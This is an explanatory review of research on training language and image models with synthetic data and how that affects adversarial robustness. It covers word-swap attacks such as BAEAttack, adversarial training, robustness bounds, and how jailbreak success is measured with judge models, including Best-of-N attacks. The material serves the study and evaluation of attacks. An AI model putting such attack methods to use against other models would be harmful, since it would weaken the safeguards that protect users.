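# Training on text generated by language models and its effect on robustness

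## Training data written by people and by language models

People used to write nearly all the text that language models learned from. Developers now also train models on synthetic data, which are examples whose text, labels or both came from another language model, called the generator. Human data are examples that people wrote and labelled. Models trained on either kind of data often get similar scores on ordinary tests, but they may not be equally robust. A robust model keeps working when the inputs get harder, less familiar or deliberately hostile.

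A classifier trained on text from a language model can be as accurate on ordinary test data as one trained on human text, yet much easier to fool with small changes in wording. *Large Language Models as Robust Data Generators in Software Analytics* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2024) compares two copies of RoBERTa, a small language model widely used for classification, that were trained to tell civil from uncivil comments in programmers' discussions of each other's code. One copy was trained on 4,485 comments by human reviewers and the other on the same number written by ChatGPT. On ordinary test comments, the first was right 95% of the time and the second 96%. The researchers then ran BAEAttack, a program that swaps important words in a comment for words of similar meaning until the classifier changes its answer. The attack succeeded on 38% of comments against the copy trained on human data and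 81% against the copy trained on ChatGPT's comments. The researchers attacked only comments that a copy had first classified correctly, so after the attack the first copy would still be right on roughly 59 of every 100 test comments, and the second on roughly 18.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, Awal and colleagues tried four other attack programs on the same two copies, and the gap was under two percentage points each time, twice in favour of the copy trained on synthetic data. Second, they seem to have split each set separately into parts for training, validation and testing. If so, the first copy was tested on human comments and the second on ChatGPT's, and swapping words may change a classifier's verdict more easily on ChatGPT's comments, whatever data it was trained on.

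### Fine-tuning, clean accuracy and adversarial evaluation

RoBERTa had been pre-trained before this experiment began, so it could already process English. In pre-training, a model learns general features of a language from a very large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as comments labelled "civil" or "uncivil". Two copies of one pre-trained model start out identical, so a researcher can fine-tune them on different data, hold everything else fixed and attribute later differences to the data. Fine-tuning two copies also takes much less computation than pre-training a model twice.

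Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test items that the model answers correctly (the 95% and 96% above). Its weakness is that the test items usually come from the same collection as the training examples. If nearly every civil comment in a collection contains the word "please", a classifier that relies only on that word will do well in both training and testing, but will misclassify civil comments that lack it. A shortcut is a surface feature like this one, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

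Adversarial evaluation tests a model on inputs that someone altered, wrote or selected to make it fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked items on which the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one or, where the model should refuse, obtains a forbidden response. Awal and colleagues require an altered input to mislead the model, remain well formed and keep the meaning of the original. The last two conditions are fairly strict for program code, because a renamed variable needs a legal name and the program must produce the same output as before. Ordinary prose has no such check, and a word swap can turn a polite comment into a rude one, in which case a classifier is not wrong to change its answer.

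### Five kinds of robustness

Researchers use the word "robustness" for several properties and measure them with different tools. Five of them matter for the comparison of human and synthetic data:

- Robustness to small edits means that the answer stays right when someone swaps a word or renames a variable without changing the meaning.
- Robustness to shortcuts means that the model has learned the task itself and doesn't lean on a surface feature that happened to go with the label.
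- Robustness to human adversaries means that the model holds up against people who write new inputs in order to fool it.
- Robustness to unfamiliar domains means that the model still works on subjects or sources of text that its training data did not cover.
- The survival of earlier abilities and refusals means that fine-tuning on one thing does not damage what the model could do before, or its habit of declining harmful requests.

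A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) studied shortcuts in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They expected synthetic data to strengthen a shortcut that their model already used, so that general scores would rise while scores on a test aimed at the shortcut fell. This pattern did not appear consistently. With enough synthetic examples, the model gained about as much on the general test as it did from human examples, though it usually scored somewhat lower on the shortcut test than it did with human examples. That is a much milder result than 81% against 38%, and both could easily be correct.

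### What the generator writes and what people write

"Synthetic data" also covers several different procedures. In the most limited one, people write the input and the generator supplies only the label, meaning the output the trained model should learn to produce. Awal and colleagues did this for code summarisation. They took 10,000 pieces of human-written Java code for training and had a language model describe what each piece does. An automatic relevance check flagged 146 of the descriptions, which two experienced Java developers then reviewed by hand. If a second model trains on the same code with human descriptions, the inputs are identical, so any difference in robustness has to come from the descriptions. The risk with this procedure is that the generator's labels may be wrong or unusually uniform.

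The generator can also work in the other direction, from label to text. One prompt in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) begins "Write a {label} review for the movie {title}", and the experimenter fills in, say, "negative" and the name of a film. Zhang and Pavlick used the same approach for language inference: their generator received the relation, such as contradiction, and then wrote both sentences. Here the generator decides what a negative review or a contradiction looks like. It may fall back on a few stock ways of expressing each label, which would hand the trained model a shortcut, and sometimes the text won't fit the label at all. Neither problem has a counterpart when the input is human and only the label is synthetic. (Mislabelled human text is a different fault, since the text at least still looks like what people write.)

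A third procedure keeps human questions and replaces the answers. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, started from Databricks-Dolly-15K, a collection of questions and instructions with human-written responses, and had models from several companies answer the same questions. The synthetic answers were on average about three times as long as the human ones. A model fine-tuned on such data learns a manner of responding rather than a small set of labels, so word swaps in the input are less of a concern than the fifth kind of robustness, which Schaffelder and Gatt studied. They found that fine-tuning on either human or synthetic answers can weaken a model's refusals.

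Finally, a language model can enlarge a human-written dataset that is too small. According to Awal and colleagues, the ChatGPT comments in the RoBERTa case were originally generated by Rahman and colleagues to supplement a human-written collection and improve the detection of uncivil comments. Awal and colleagues instead used them to replace human comments. The same 4,485 comments can therefore be used to test either whether adding synthetic data to human data helps or whether replacing human data with it hurts. When synthetic data is added, the model still sees every human example. It could well gain robustness from material that would make it less robust if it saw nothing else, and the outcome presumably depends on the proportions.

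### How much synthetic data developers use

The clearest figures come from developers who release their models publicly. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the pre-training of a model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. The data company DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic text while preparing the data. About 6.5 trillion are rephrased web documents, roughly one trillion are multilingual text and some 800 billion are code. If all of it went into the mix, it would make up around 40%, but the report doesn't include that figure.

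Rephrasing falls between the procedures above, because a model rewords a document that a person wrote. The model may turn the document into question-and-answer pairs, give it a more instructive tone or pack the information more densely. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company Pleias and several universities, lists MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among the developers whose recent releases rely on some form of rephrasing. Developers of code models use similar methods. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), that model's pre-training data of about 10.6 trillion tokens includes synthetic question answering, code review, code rewriting and translation between programming languages, alongside raw code from public repositories.

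A few developers have trained models mostly or entirely on synthetic text. Phi-1.5, in 2023, learned mostly from synthetic textbooks, though later Phi models went back to including curated web text. The Pleias group trained its models only on synthetic text, generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its 600-million-parameter model beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had received extra training in the answer format. It scored lower than another developer's model of similar size on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. The 16-point lead is in clean accuracy, which can stay level or even improve while robustness to an attack drops, as in the RoBERTa case.

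Much less is public about the leading closed models. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the training data contained more than ten trillion tokens of text and included synthetic text and images, some of them from Anthropic models that are not on the market. The document does not give the synthetic share, and an outside assessment, AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), criticised it for not listing the models that generated the synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had each posted documents on their training data in response to AB 2013, a Californian transparency law. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported that both filings list synthetic data alongside human-generated data and that neither identifies a specific dataset. Outsiders therefore know that these companies use synthetic data but have no good way to tell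 how much of the total it makes up.

The large published volumes of synthetic text, which run to trillions of tokens, are for pre-training, whereas the RoBERTa comparison concerns fine-tuning on a few thousand comments. This difference limits what the experiments can show about current practice. Their results may well hold at the larger scale, but that would need to be demonstrated.

### Why developers use it

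The most obvious reason to generate training data with a language model is that building a dataset by hand takes time and labour, as Zhang and Pavlick point out. A generator needs only a modest number of examples to imitate and can then produce many more. Theirs learned from about 390,000 human-written inference examples and produced more than 1.8 million new ones. It is less clear how much new information those contain, since the generator's only task-specific training data was the original 390,000 examples.

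Human text is also becoming harder to get. Schaffelder and Gatt cite concern that the supply will fall short of demand in the medium term, and *It's All Training* adds that some site owners now try to keep their pages out of training sets. The same paper says generated text would be useful even if human text were plentiful, because web pages contain little explicit step-by-step reasoning and a generator can write as much of it as a developer wants. A developer who generates text from a chosen set of articles also has more control over which facts the model memorises.

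### Human data as the benchmark

Awal and colleagues note that researchers have traditionally treated human data as the gold standard, and experiments on synthetic data mostly use it as the baseline. Zhang and Pavlick caution that data written or checked by people can carry biases, and that a generator's broad knowledge might correct some of them. Crowd workers, who write many of these datasets, also leave shortcuts in them. A finding that synthetic data does no worse than human data can therefore mean either that both are good or that both have the same fault.

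Making a comparison fair can also change the benchmark. Human review comments tend to be longer than ChatGPT's, so Awal and colleagues discarded every human comment longer than ChatGPT's longest and drew their 4,485 from the 10,000 or so that remained. This removed an obvious difference between the two sets, but it also meant that the copy of RoBERTa that did better against BAEAttack had been trained only on short human comments. We can't tell from this experiment how a copy trained on the full range would have done.

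## When robustness carries over from synthetic to real inputs

A model trained on synthetic data will mostly receive inputs from people once it is in use, so it matters how much of its robustness on synthetic inputs carries over to real ones. The most exact result on this comes from work on images. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) proves that the gap between a classifier's average robustness on real data and on synthetic data is at most a certain distance between the two kinds of data. Nothing in the proof is specific to images, but it requires a fixed set of labels and a measure of how far apart two inputs are, and such a measure is much harder to find for texts.

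### Average robustness and what reduces it

Take a photograph of a truck and look for the smallest alteration that makes a classifier answer anything other than "truck". The size of that alteration is the classifier's robustness on that photograph, and it is zero if the classifier was wrong to begin with. Average robustness is the mean of these sizes over all inputs. For a classifier $h$, a source of labelled data $D$ and a distance $d$,

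$$\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $x'$ ranges over every input to which the classifier gives some other label. (Robust accuracy works differently: it fixes the size of the alteration in advance and counts the inputs that still get the right answer.)

Now suppose a developer draws a training sample $\hat S$ from a synthetic source $\tilde D$ and trains $h$ on it, but cares about the real source $D$. Robustness on real data then splits into three parts:

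$$\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)=\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\hat S)+\underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\hat S)}_{\text{generalisation}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)}_{\text{distribution shift}}$$

A model may be less robust on real inputs than on its training examples for two reasons. It may lose some robustness on fresh examples from the same generator (the generalisation penalty) and some more when real inputs replace synthetic ones (the distribution-shift penalty). In the worst case, its robustness on real inputs is its robustness on the training sample minus both penalties. Generating more data reduces only the generalisation penalty. A model trained on ten million examples from a poor generator can have a very small generalisation penalty and still do badly on real inputs.

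### The bound

Sehwag and colleagues limit the distribution-shift penalty with a quantity that they call conditional Wasserstein distance. Imagine turning the synthetic examples of one class into the real examples of that class by moving each of them some distance. There are many ways to match starting points with destinations, and the Wasserstein distance is the average length of a move under the cheapest matching. The conditional version does this within each class and then averages over the classes:

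$$\mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\Big[\inf_{J}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x'')\sim J}\big[d(x,x'')\big]\Big]$$

Here $J$ ranges over all ways of matching the real inputs $x$ that have label $y$ with the synthetic inputs $x''$ that have the same label. Theorem 1 of the paper then says that if every label is equally common in both sources, every classifier $h$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)\big|\le \mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D).$$

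The proof matches each real input $x$ with a synthetic input $x''$ that has the same correct label, choosing pairs that minimize the average distance between them. Let $x'$ be the nearest point to $x''$ at which the classifier gives a wrong label. That label is also wrong for $x$, so the nearest error to $x$ is no farther away than the distance from $x$ to $x''$ plus the distance from $x''$ to $x'$. Averaged over all pairs, the first distance is the conditional Wasserstein distance and the second is the average robustness on synthetic data. Average robustness on real data is therefore at most the sum of the two. Swapping real and synthetic inputs in the argument gives the bound in the other direction.

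The researchers also checked the inequality on artificial data with ten classes. They drew the data from normal distributions, for which a formula gives a slightly looser version of the distance. The measured gap in robustness stayed below that value.

### An example on a line

Suppose the real inputs are the numbers 1 and 3 for the positive class and −1 and −3 for the negative class, all equally common. The generator produces only the easy cases, 3 and −3. To turn the synthetic positive class into the real one, half of the examples at 3 must move two units to 1, so the average move is 1. The average is the same for the negative class, so the conditional Wasserstein distance is 1.

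Suppose training puts the boundary between the classes at 0. The real inputs are at distances 1, 3, 1 and 3 from it, so their average robustness is 2. The average on synthetic data is 3, and the difference of 1 is the largest the theorem allows.

A boundary at 2, with everything above it counted as positive, would fit the synthetic data equally well. The real input at 1 is now on the wrong side, so it counts as a distance of zero. The other three are 1, 3 and 5 away from the boundary, so the average distance over all four is 2.25.

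| | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on synthetic inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on real inputs | 100% | 75% |
| Average robustness on synthetic inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Average robustness on real inputs | 2 | 2.25 |

Neither measurement on synthetic data distinguishes the two boundaries, because the generator left out the hard cases near the middle that would have exposed the bad one. A developer who tests only on more output from the same generator will not notice the problem.

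The last row shows a different problem, because average robustness on real data rises even though the classifier now gets a quarter of the real inputs wrong. Moving the boundary from 0 to 2 adds two units of robustness for each of the inputs at −1 and −3, while a misclassified input counts as zero however far it is from the boundary. Ranking the two classifiers by average robustness would therefore favor the worse one. Robust accuracy ranks them correctly, at least for small attacks. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.5, robust accuracy is 100% with the boundary at 0 and 75% with the boundary at 2.

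One of the two obvious repairs is to add real examples, since a single training example at 1 rules out the boundary at 2. Sehwag and colleagues also have a theorem for mixtures. If a share $p$ of the data is real, the bound shrinks to $(1-p)$ times the distance. They expect this to help little, because synthetic examples usually far outnumber real ones. But the theorem covers only the gap for a given classifier, and in this example the real input helps by changing which classifier training produces.

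The other repair is adversarial training. For each example, a program searches for the small change that most misleads the model, and the model then learns from the changed example with the original label. If the model must answer correctly everywhere within 2.5 units of 3 or −3, the boundary must fall between −0.5 and 0.5, which puts all four real inputs on the right side. This is partly luck, because the true boundary happens to lie midway between the synthetic inputs.

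### Which generators help

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of real images, and Sehwag and colleagues note that the distance is hard to calculate from samples alone. They instead train a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell real images from synthetic ones. But a standard network was right at least 98% of the time for all seven generators they tried, so its accuracy hardly distinguished the close imitations from the poor ones.

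They therefore let an attacker alter every image by up to $\epsilon$ and trained the discriminator to withstand this. If synthetic images lie close to real ones, tiny alterations make the two kinds indistinguishable and accuracy soon drops to 50%, which is guessing. If they lie far apart, accuracy stays high for longer. The measure, which the paper calls ARC, is the area between the accuracy of the best such discriminator and the 50% line:

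$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty\Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\epsilon(D,\tilde D)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\epsilon$$

To test ARC, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each of seven generators, they adversarially trained a classifier on a million generated images alone, then attacked it on the real test images. Robust accuracy ranged from 32.4% for the worst generator to 53.1% for the best, and ARC ranked all seven correctly. Rankings by Fréchet inception distance, the usual measure of image quality, were off by 1.7 places on average.

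Clean accuracy did not reliably predict robustness either. With ordinary training, classifiers trained on images from the generator E2GAN scored 92.7% on unaltered test images, and those trained on StyleGAN images scored 91.2%. With adversarial training, StyleGAN's images produced the more robust classifier, at 45.0% compared with 39.6% for E2GAN.

ARC is still only a ranking tool, and seven generators is a small sample. The paper proves that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, but guaranteeing robustness would require an upper bound on the distance, not a lower one. The discriminator also isn't given the labels, so a generator would get the same ARC even if it labeled every image incorrectly.

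### Generated images as a supplement

Sehwag and colleagues then added generated images to real ones. In their best result on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 53.1% to 60.6% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0%. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack was AutoAttack, a fixed set of attack programs that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for its public ranking of robust image classifiers.

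This experiment differs from the RoBERTa comparison in that both the baseline and the improved model were trained adversarially, and half of every training batch was real. The synthetic half came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. When the researchers used StyleGAN's images instead, clean accuracy still rose, to 86.0%, but robust accuracy fell to 52.5%.

In the same paper, a classifier trained only on a million diffusion images reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 real images. The synthetic set was twenty times as large, so we can't say which kind of image improves robustness more.

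*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports similar gains and examines how the proportion of generated images affects them. In one test, the researchers made extremely blurry images by sampling from a simple statistical summary of each class. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when these images made up a fifth of each batch, but fell when they made up more than half.

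They also worked out conditions under which a classifier with unlimited capacity could learn as much from generated images as from real ones. The labels must be accurate, the generator must not produce images that fool the classifier supplying the labels, and every kind of realistic image must have some chance of appearing. The generator on the number line fails the last condition because it never produces 1 or −1.

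Later results are higher, but how much of the gain comes from the synthetic images is harder to tell. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10 after working out how to divide computation between model size and data. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues report 71.54% on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, and credit both synthetic data and larger models.

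*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison on ImageNet. They adversarially trained two types of network with and without four million generated images. With the generated images, robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.3% for one type and from 51.6% to 54.9% for the other. However, the second type's robust accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.8% against a different attack, which limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each colour value. A gain against one attack can therefore come with a loss against another, even when both attacks make only small edits.

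Huang and colleagues also doubt that better image quality is the main reason generated images help. They cite an observation that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, which would make them a bit like the 3 and −3 in the example. Easy examples could still improve robustness if adversarial training keeps the boundary well away from them and real images provide the harder cases. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with the training methods that work.

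### Do generated images resemble the test?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that these gains may be inflated because the models effectively train on near-duplicates of the test images. They found that large synthetic sets contain images much more similar to the test images than the original training images are, and that the gains were largest on test images with the closest synthetic counterparts. Training on only the most similar 1% or so of the synthetic images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

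This can happen without a leak. Test and training images come from the same collection, so a generator that imitates the collection well will make some images close to test images if it makes millions. Four years earlier, Gowal and colleagues had measured something related with generators trained only on the training images. Of the images from their best generator, 29.29% had their nearest neighbour in the training set and 29.17% in the test set, while most of the others were closest to another generated image. They took the similar shares as a good sign, because a generator that merely copied its training images would make images much closer to the training set than to the test set.

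The 1% experiment shows where the benefit is concentrated. It is less damaging than it sounds, though, because picking the images closest to the test presumably means looking at the test images first, and a developer without access to them might not have got the same result from so few.

No one seems to have published a reply to Pan and colleagues, and part of their objection looks right to me. "Near-duplicate" may be too strong a term, but a high score on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of robustness on photographs from other sources.

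### The premises applied to language

The theorem requires a distance between inputs, and every candidate for text has a drawback. Counting changed words is simple, but changing one word can reverse the meaning, as when "this patch is fine" becomes "this patch is useless". Gowal and colleagues assume that the attack cannot turn one realistic image into another with a different correct label. This is plausible when each colour value moves by at most 8 steps in 255, but the same assumption is false for text when the attack can change even one word. Average robustness would then count a justified change of answer as a failure.

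Word counts also make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose a human comment and its closest synthetic match differ in 15 words, while an attack typically needs to swap two or three. The theorem then allows a gap of up to 15 words between two quantities that are both around 2 or 3, which rules out nothing. A developer could instead use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists. Distances would then depend on which texts the model represents as similar, and a limit on word swaps would no longer match any fixed distance. A version of ARC for text would have the same problem, since someone must decide which changes the attacker may make.

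The requirement that label proportions match is easier to meet, but ignoring it can change the result. For example, if all positive inputs lie at 3 and all negative inputs at −3, in both the real and synthetic data, the distance between the two datasets within each class is zero. With the boundary at 2 and half the real inputs positive, average robustness on real data is 3. If 90% of the synthetic inputs are positive, average robustness on synthetic data is 1.4, and the gap of 1.6 comes entirely from the proportions. An experimenter who asks a generator for a given label, as Zhang and Pavlick did, can request the right number of each. Open-ended answers of the kind that Schaffelder and Gatt studied have no fixed set of labels to match, so the theorem does not apply to them as it stands.

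Even when its premises hold, the theorem sets only an upper limit on the gap. In the example, a synthetic set with inputs at 2 and −2 is also at distance 1 from the real inputs, but with the boundary at 0, average robustness is 2 on both sets, so there is no gap. A model trained on ChatGPT's comments will therefore not necessarily be fragile just because those comments read differently from human ones. Sehwag and colleagues prove that no better general bound exists for a given classifier, because for any classifier one can construct a synthetic source that produces the largest gap the theorem allows. They leave open whether some training method would reliably produce a smaller one.

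The theorem also concerns one classifier on two kinds of data, whereas the RoBERTa experiment compared two classifiers, possibly each on its own kind of comment. Without a usable distance between texts, the theorem can't narrow down how robust the copy trained on ChatGPT's comments would be on human ones. Finding out would require running the attack on both copies with the same human comments.

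## Measuring robustness and making a fair comparison

Two standard measures of robustness, attack success rate and accuracy under attack, can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model answers 96 of 100 test items correctly and an attack flips half of those answers, leaving 48 correct. A second model answers 80 correctly and the attack flips 45% of them, leaving 44. The second model has the lower attack success rate, but the first has the higher accuracy under attack.

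### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Let $N$ be the number of test items, $C$ the number that the model answers correctly before the attack, and $S$ the number of those answers that the attack turns into errors. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{attack success rate}=\frac{S}{C},$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{C-S}{N}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

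The attack success rate covers only the items that a model gets right without an attack. A weak model can therefore have a low rate because the hard items are excluded. Robust accuracy counts all items, so it is more useful to anyone who needs correct answers. But it rises both when a model resists attacks better and when it is more accurate without an attack. Readers can calculate any one of clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate from the other two.

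The two attack success rates in the example also cover different items. The second model's rate covers only the 80 items it answered correctly, and those are probably easier than the first model's 96. A researcher can remove this difference by attacking only the items that both models answered correctly before the attack.

Sampling error matters too. Awal and colleagues held out about 670 comments (15%) from each set of 4,485 for testing. With test sets of that size, the difference between two attack success rates has a standard error of up to 2.8 points. Chance could easily produce a gap of a point or two, but not the 43-point gap they found with BAEAttack on RoBERTa.

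Rare failures need much larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a test without a single harmful answer should count in a model's favour. If the model gives harmful answers either at rate $p$ or at half that rate, such a result on $n$ independent prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

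If a model complies with a fraction $p$ of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all of $n$ independently sampled requests is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, this chance falls to about 1% at 458 requests. When $p$ is 0.1%, it takes about 4,600 requests to fall that far. So if one model fine-tuned on human answers and another fine-tuned on synthetic answers both refuse all of 100 harmful requests, that is weak evidence that they are equally safe.

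### Number of queries and size of edits

An attack program tries many versions of a text on the target model, and each try is a query. The average number of model queries is the total number of queries divided by the number of items attacked. Awal and colleagues treat a higher average as a sign of robustness, since the attacker has to work harder.

The average number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how it searches. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who swapped words by hand needed 10.9 queries on average to flip a classifier's answer, whereas some programs needed thousands. Many programs also start by deleting each word in turn to see which ones matter, so longer texts take more queries regardless of the model. Query counts are therefore comparable only when the attack and its rule for giving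 up are the same and the texts are of similar length.

A second group of measures compares the altered input with the original. For program code, the identifier change rate is the number of variable and function names that the attack changed, divided by the number it could have changed. The token change rate does the same for all the tokens in the code. For prose, the Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The Jaccard similarity of two texts with word sets $A$ and $B$ is the share of their words that they have in common:

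$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

These measures all ignore meaning. "This patch is fine" and "this patch is useless" share three of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6. "This patch is fine" and "this patch looks good" share two of six, so theirs is 0.33. The opposite verdict therefore scores as more similar than the paraphrase. Comparing the lists of numbers that a language model produces for the two texts handles paraphrase better, but opposites often still count as similar because they occur in much the same contexts.

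It is also unclear whether small edits are a good result. Awal and colleagues treat them as a sign of high-quality adversarial examples, which makes sense if the examples are to serve as further training data. But small edits count against the model being tested, because a model that fails only after large edits is harder to fool. Average robustness, when defined as a distance, measures this. Average edit sizes also usually cover only successful attacks, so if a model resists nearly all of them, its average comes from the few items on which it was weakest.

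### Altered test sets and challenge sets

An attack searches for the most damaging change to each item. A cheaper test alters every item once in advance, for example with typing errors, synonyms or a translation into another language and back, and then compares scores. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, did this for models that write programs from a description. They measured relative degradation, the fraction of its original score that a model loses on the altered items. If the model scores $s$ on the original items and $s'$ on the altered ones, its relative degradation is

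$$1-\frac{s'}{s}.$$

The score is pass@$k$, the share of tasks for which at least one of the model's top $k$ programs passes the tests. Liu and colleagues set $k$ to 1. A model that falls from 40% to 34% has a relative degradation of 0.15, while one that falls from 10% to 9% has a relative degradation of only 0.10, even though it solves far fewer tasks.

Relative degradation would equal the attack success rate if altering the items could only turn right answers into wrong ones. But alterations fixed in advance also turn some wrong answers into right ones, and these gains offset losses. A model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has a relative degradation of zero, the same as a model whose answers never change. Low relative degradation is also poor evidence that a model resists deliberate attacks, because one random typing error is a much weaker test than a search through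 hundreds of edits.

A challenge set measures reliance on a known shortcut. It consists of items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the score is the share answered correctly. For a classifier that treats "please" as proof of civility, the set would contain rude comments that include "please". If it contained nothing else, a classifier that called every comment uncivil would score 100%. A challenge set therefore needs items with each label, and its score only makes sense next to a score on an ordinary test. A good score also does not rule out reliance on shortcuts that the set's designers did not think of.

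### Error rates against human adversaries

When people write new questions to fool a model, some of the apparent errors come from bad questions. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) therefore introduces the validated model error rate, which is the share of questions that the model gets wrong and that an expert confirms are valid. The experts skipped questions that the model answered correctly, after a check of 50 such questions found no invalid ones.

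Some people write many more questions than others, so the researchers calculate a rate for each person and then average the rates:

$$\text{macro-averaged rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i}{m_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $m_i$ is how many questions person $i$ wrote and $e_i$ is how many confirmed errors those questions produced. Suppose one person writes 50 questions and fools the model 5 times, while another writes 5 and fools it twice. The pooled rate is 7 out of 55, or about 13%, but the average of the two personal rates is 25%. Averaging the personal rates stops one prolific writer from dominating the result, but it gives a lot of weight to people who wrote very few questions.

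The error rate also depends on how skilled, patient and well paid the people are. The researchers assigned people to models at random and did not tell them which model they faced, so these differences should roughly even out within the experiment. The differences remain between experiments, so an error rate of 10% in one paper is not comparable with 10% in another.

### Harmfulness scores from a model acting as judge

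To find out whether a model has complied with a harmful request, researchers usually have a second model score the answer for harmfulness, because open-ended answers have no fixed label to check against. If the score exceeds a threshold, the attack counts as a success.

The judge's mistakes then become part of the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected size of the effect. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers is truly harmful, and the judge flags a share $t$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the measured rate will on average be

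$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, half of each system's answers are harmful, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. The judge's overall accuracy does not rule out such a bias.

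Judges can be right much less than 80% of the time on the answers that matter most. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were right less than 60% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold did not help much.

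The people rated only answers that another judge had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Accuracy over all answers would be much higher. But the flagged answers are the ones counted in an attack success rate, and people found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper seems to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

False alarms distort measured success rates most when an attack has many tries. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, can make up to 10,000 attempts at a single request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. Using a panel of judges does not reliably solve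 the problem, because for some requests almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

Judge errors can distort a comparison of training data because the data changes how a model writes. Schaffelder and Gatt's synthetic answers, for example, were much longer than the human ones, and a model fine-tuned on them will probably write longer answers too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured attack success falls as answers get longer, and that judge models prefer their own writing. A judge could therefore favour one trained model over the other even if both comply with harmful requests equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system, which requires people to label a sample of answers from each.

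### Altered text that no longer means the same

An attack on a classifier shows a real weakness only if human readers would still give the altered text its original label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls this validity and tests it by comparing people's accuracy on altered texts with their accuracy on the originals. The originals are a necessary baseline because people also misread ordinary text. An altered text can be valid even if its meaning changes. For example, a review is still negative if "the plot is dull" becomes "the acting is dull".

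Attack programs often change the meaning of the text they alter. For *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowd workers judged whether each word swap from several attacks preserved the meaning. For every attack, they tended to disagree that it did, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

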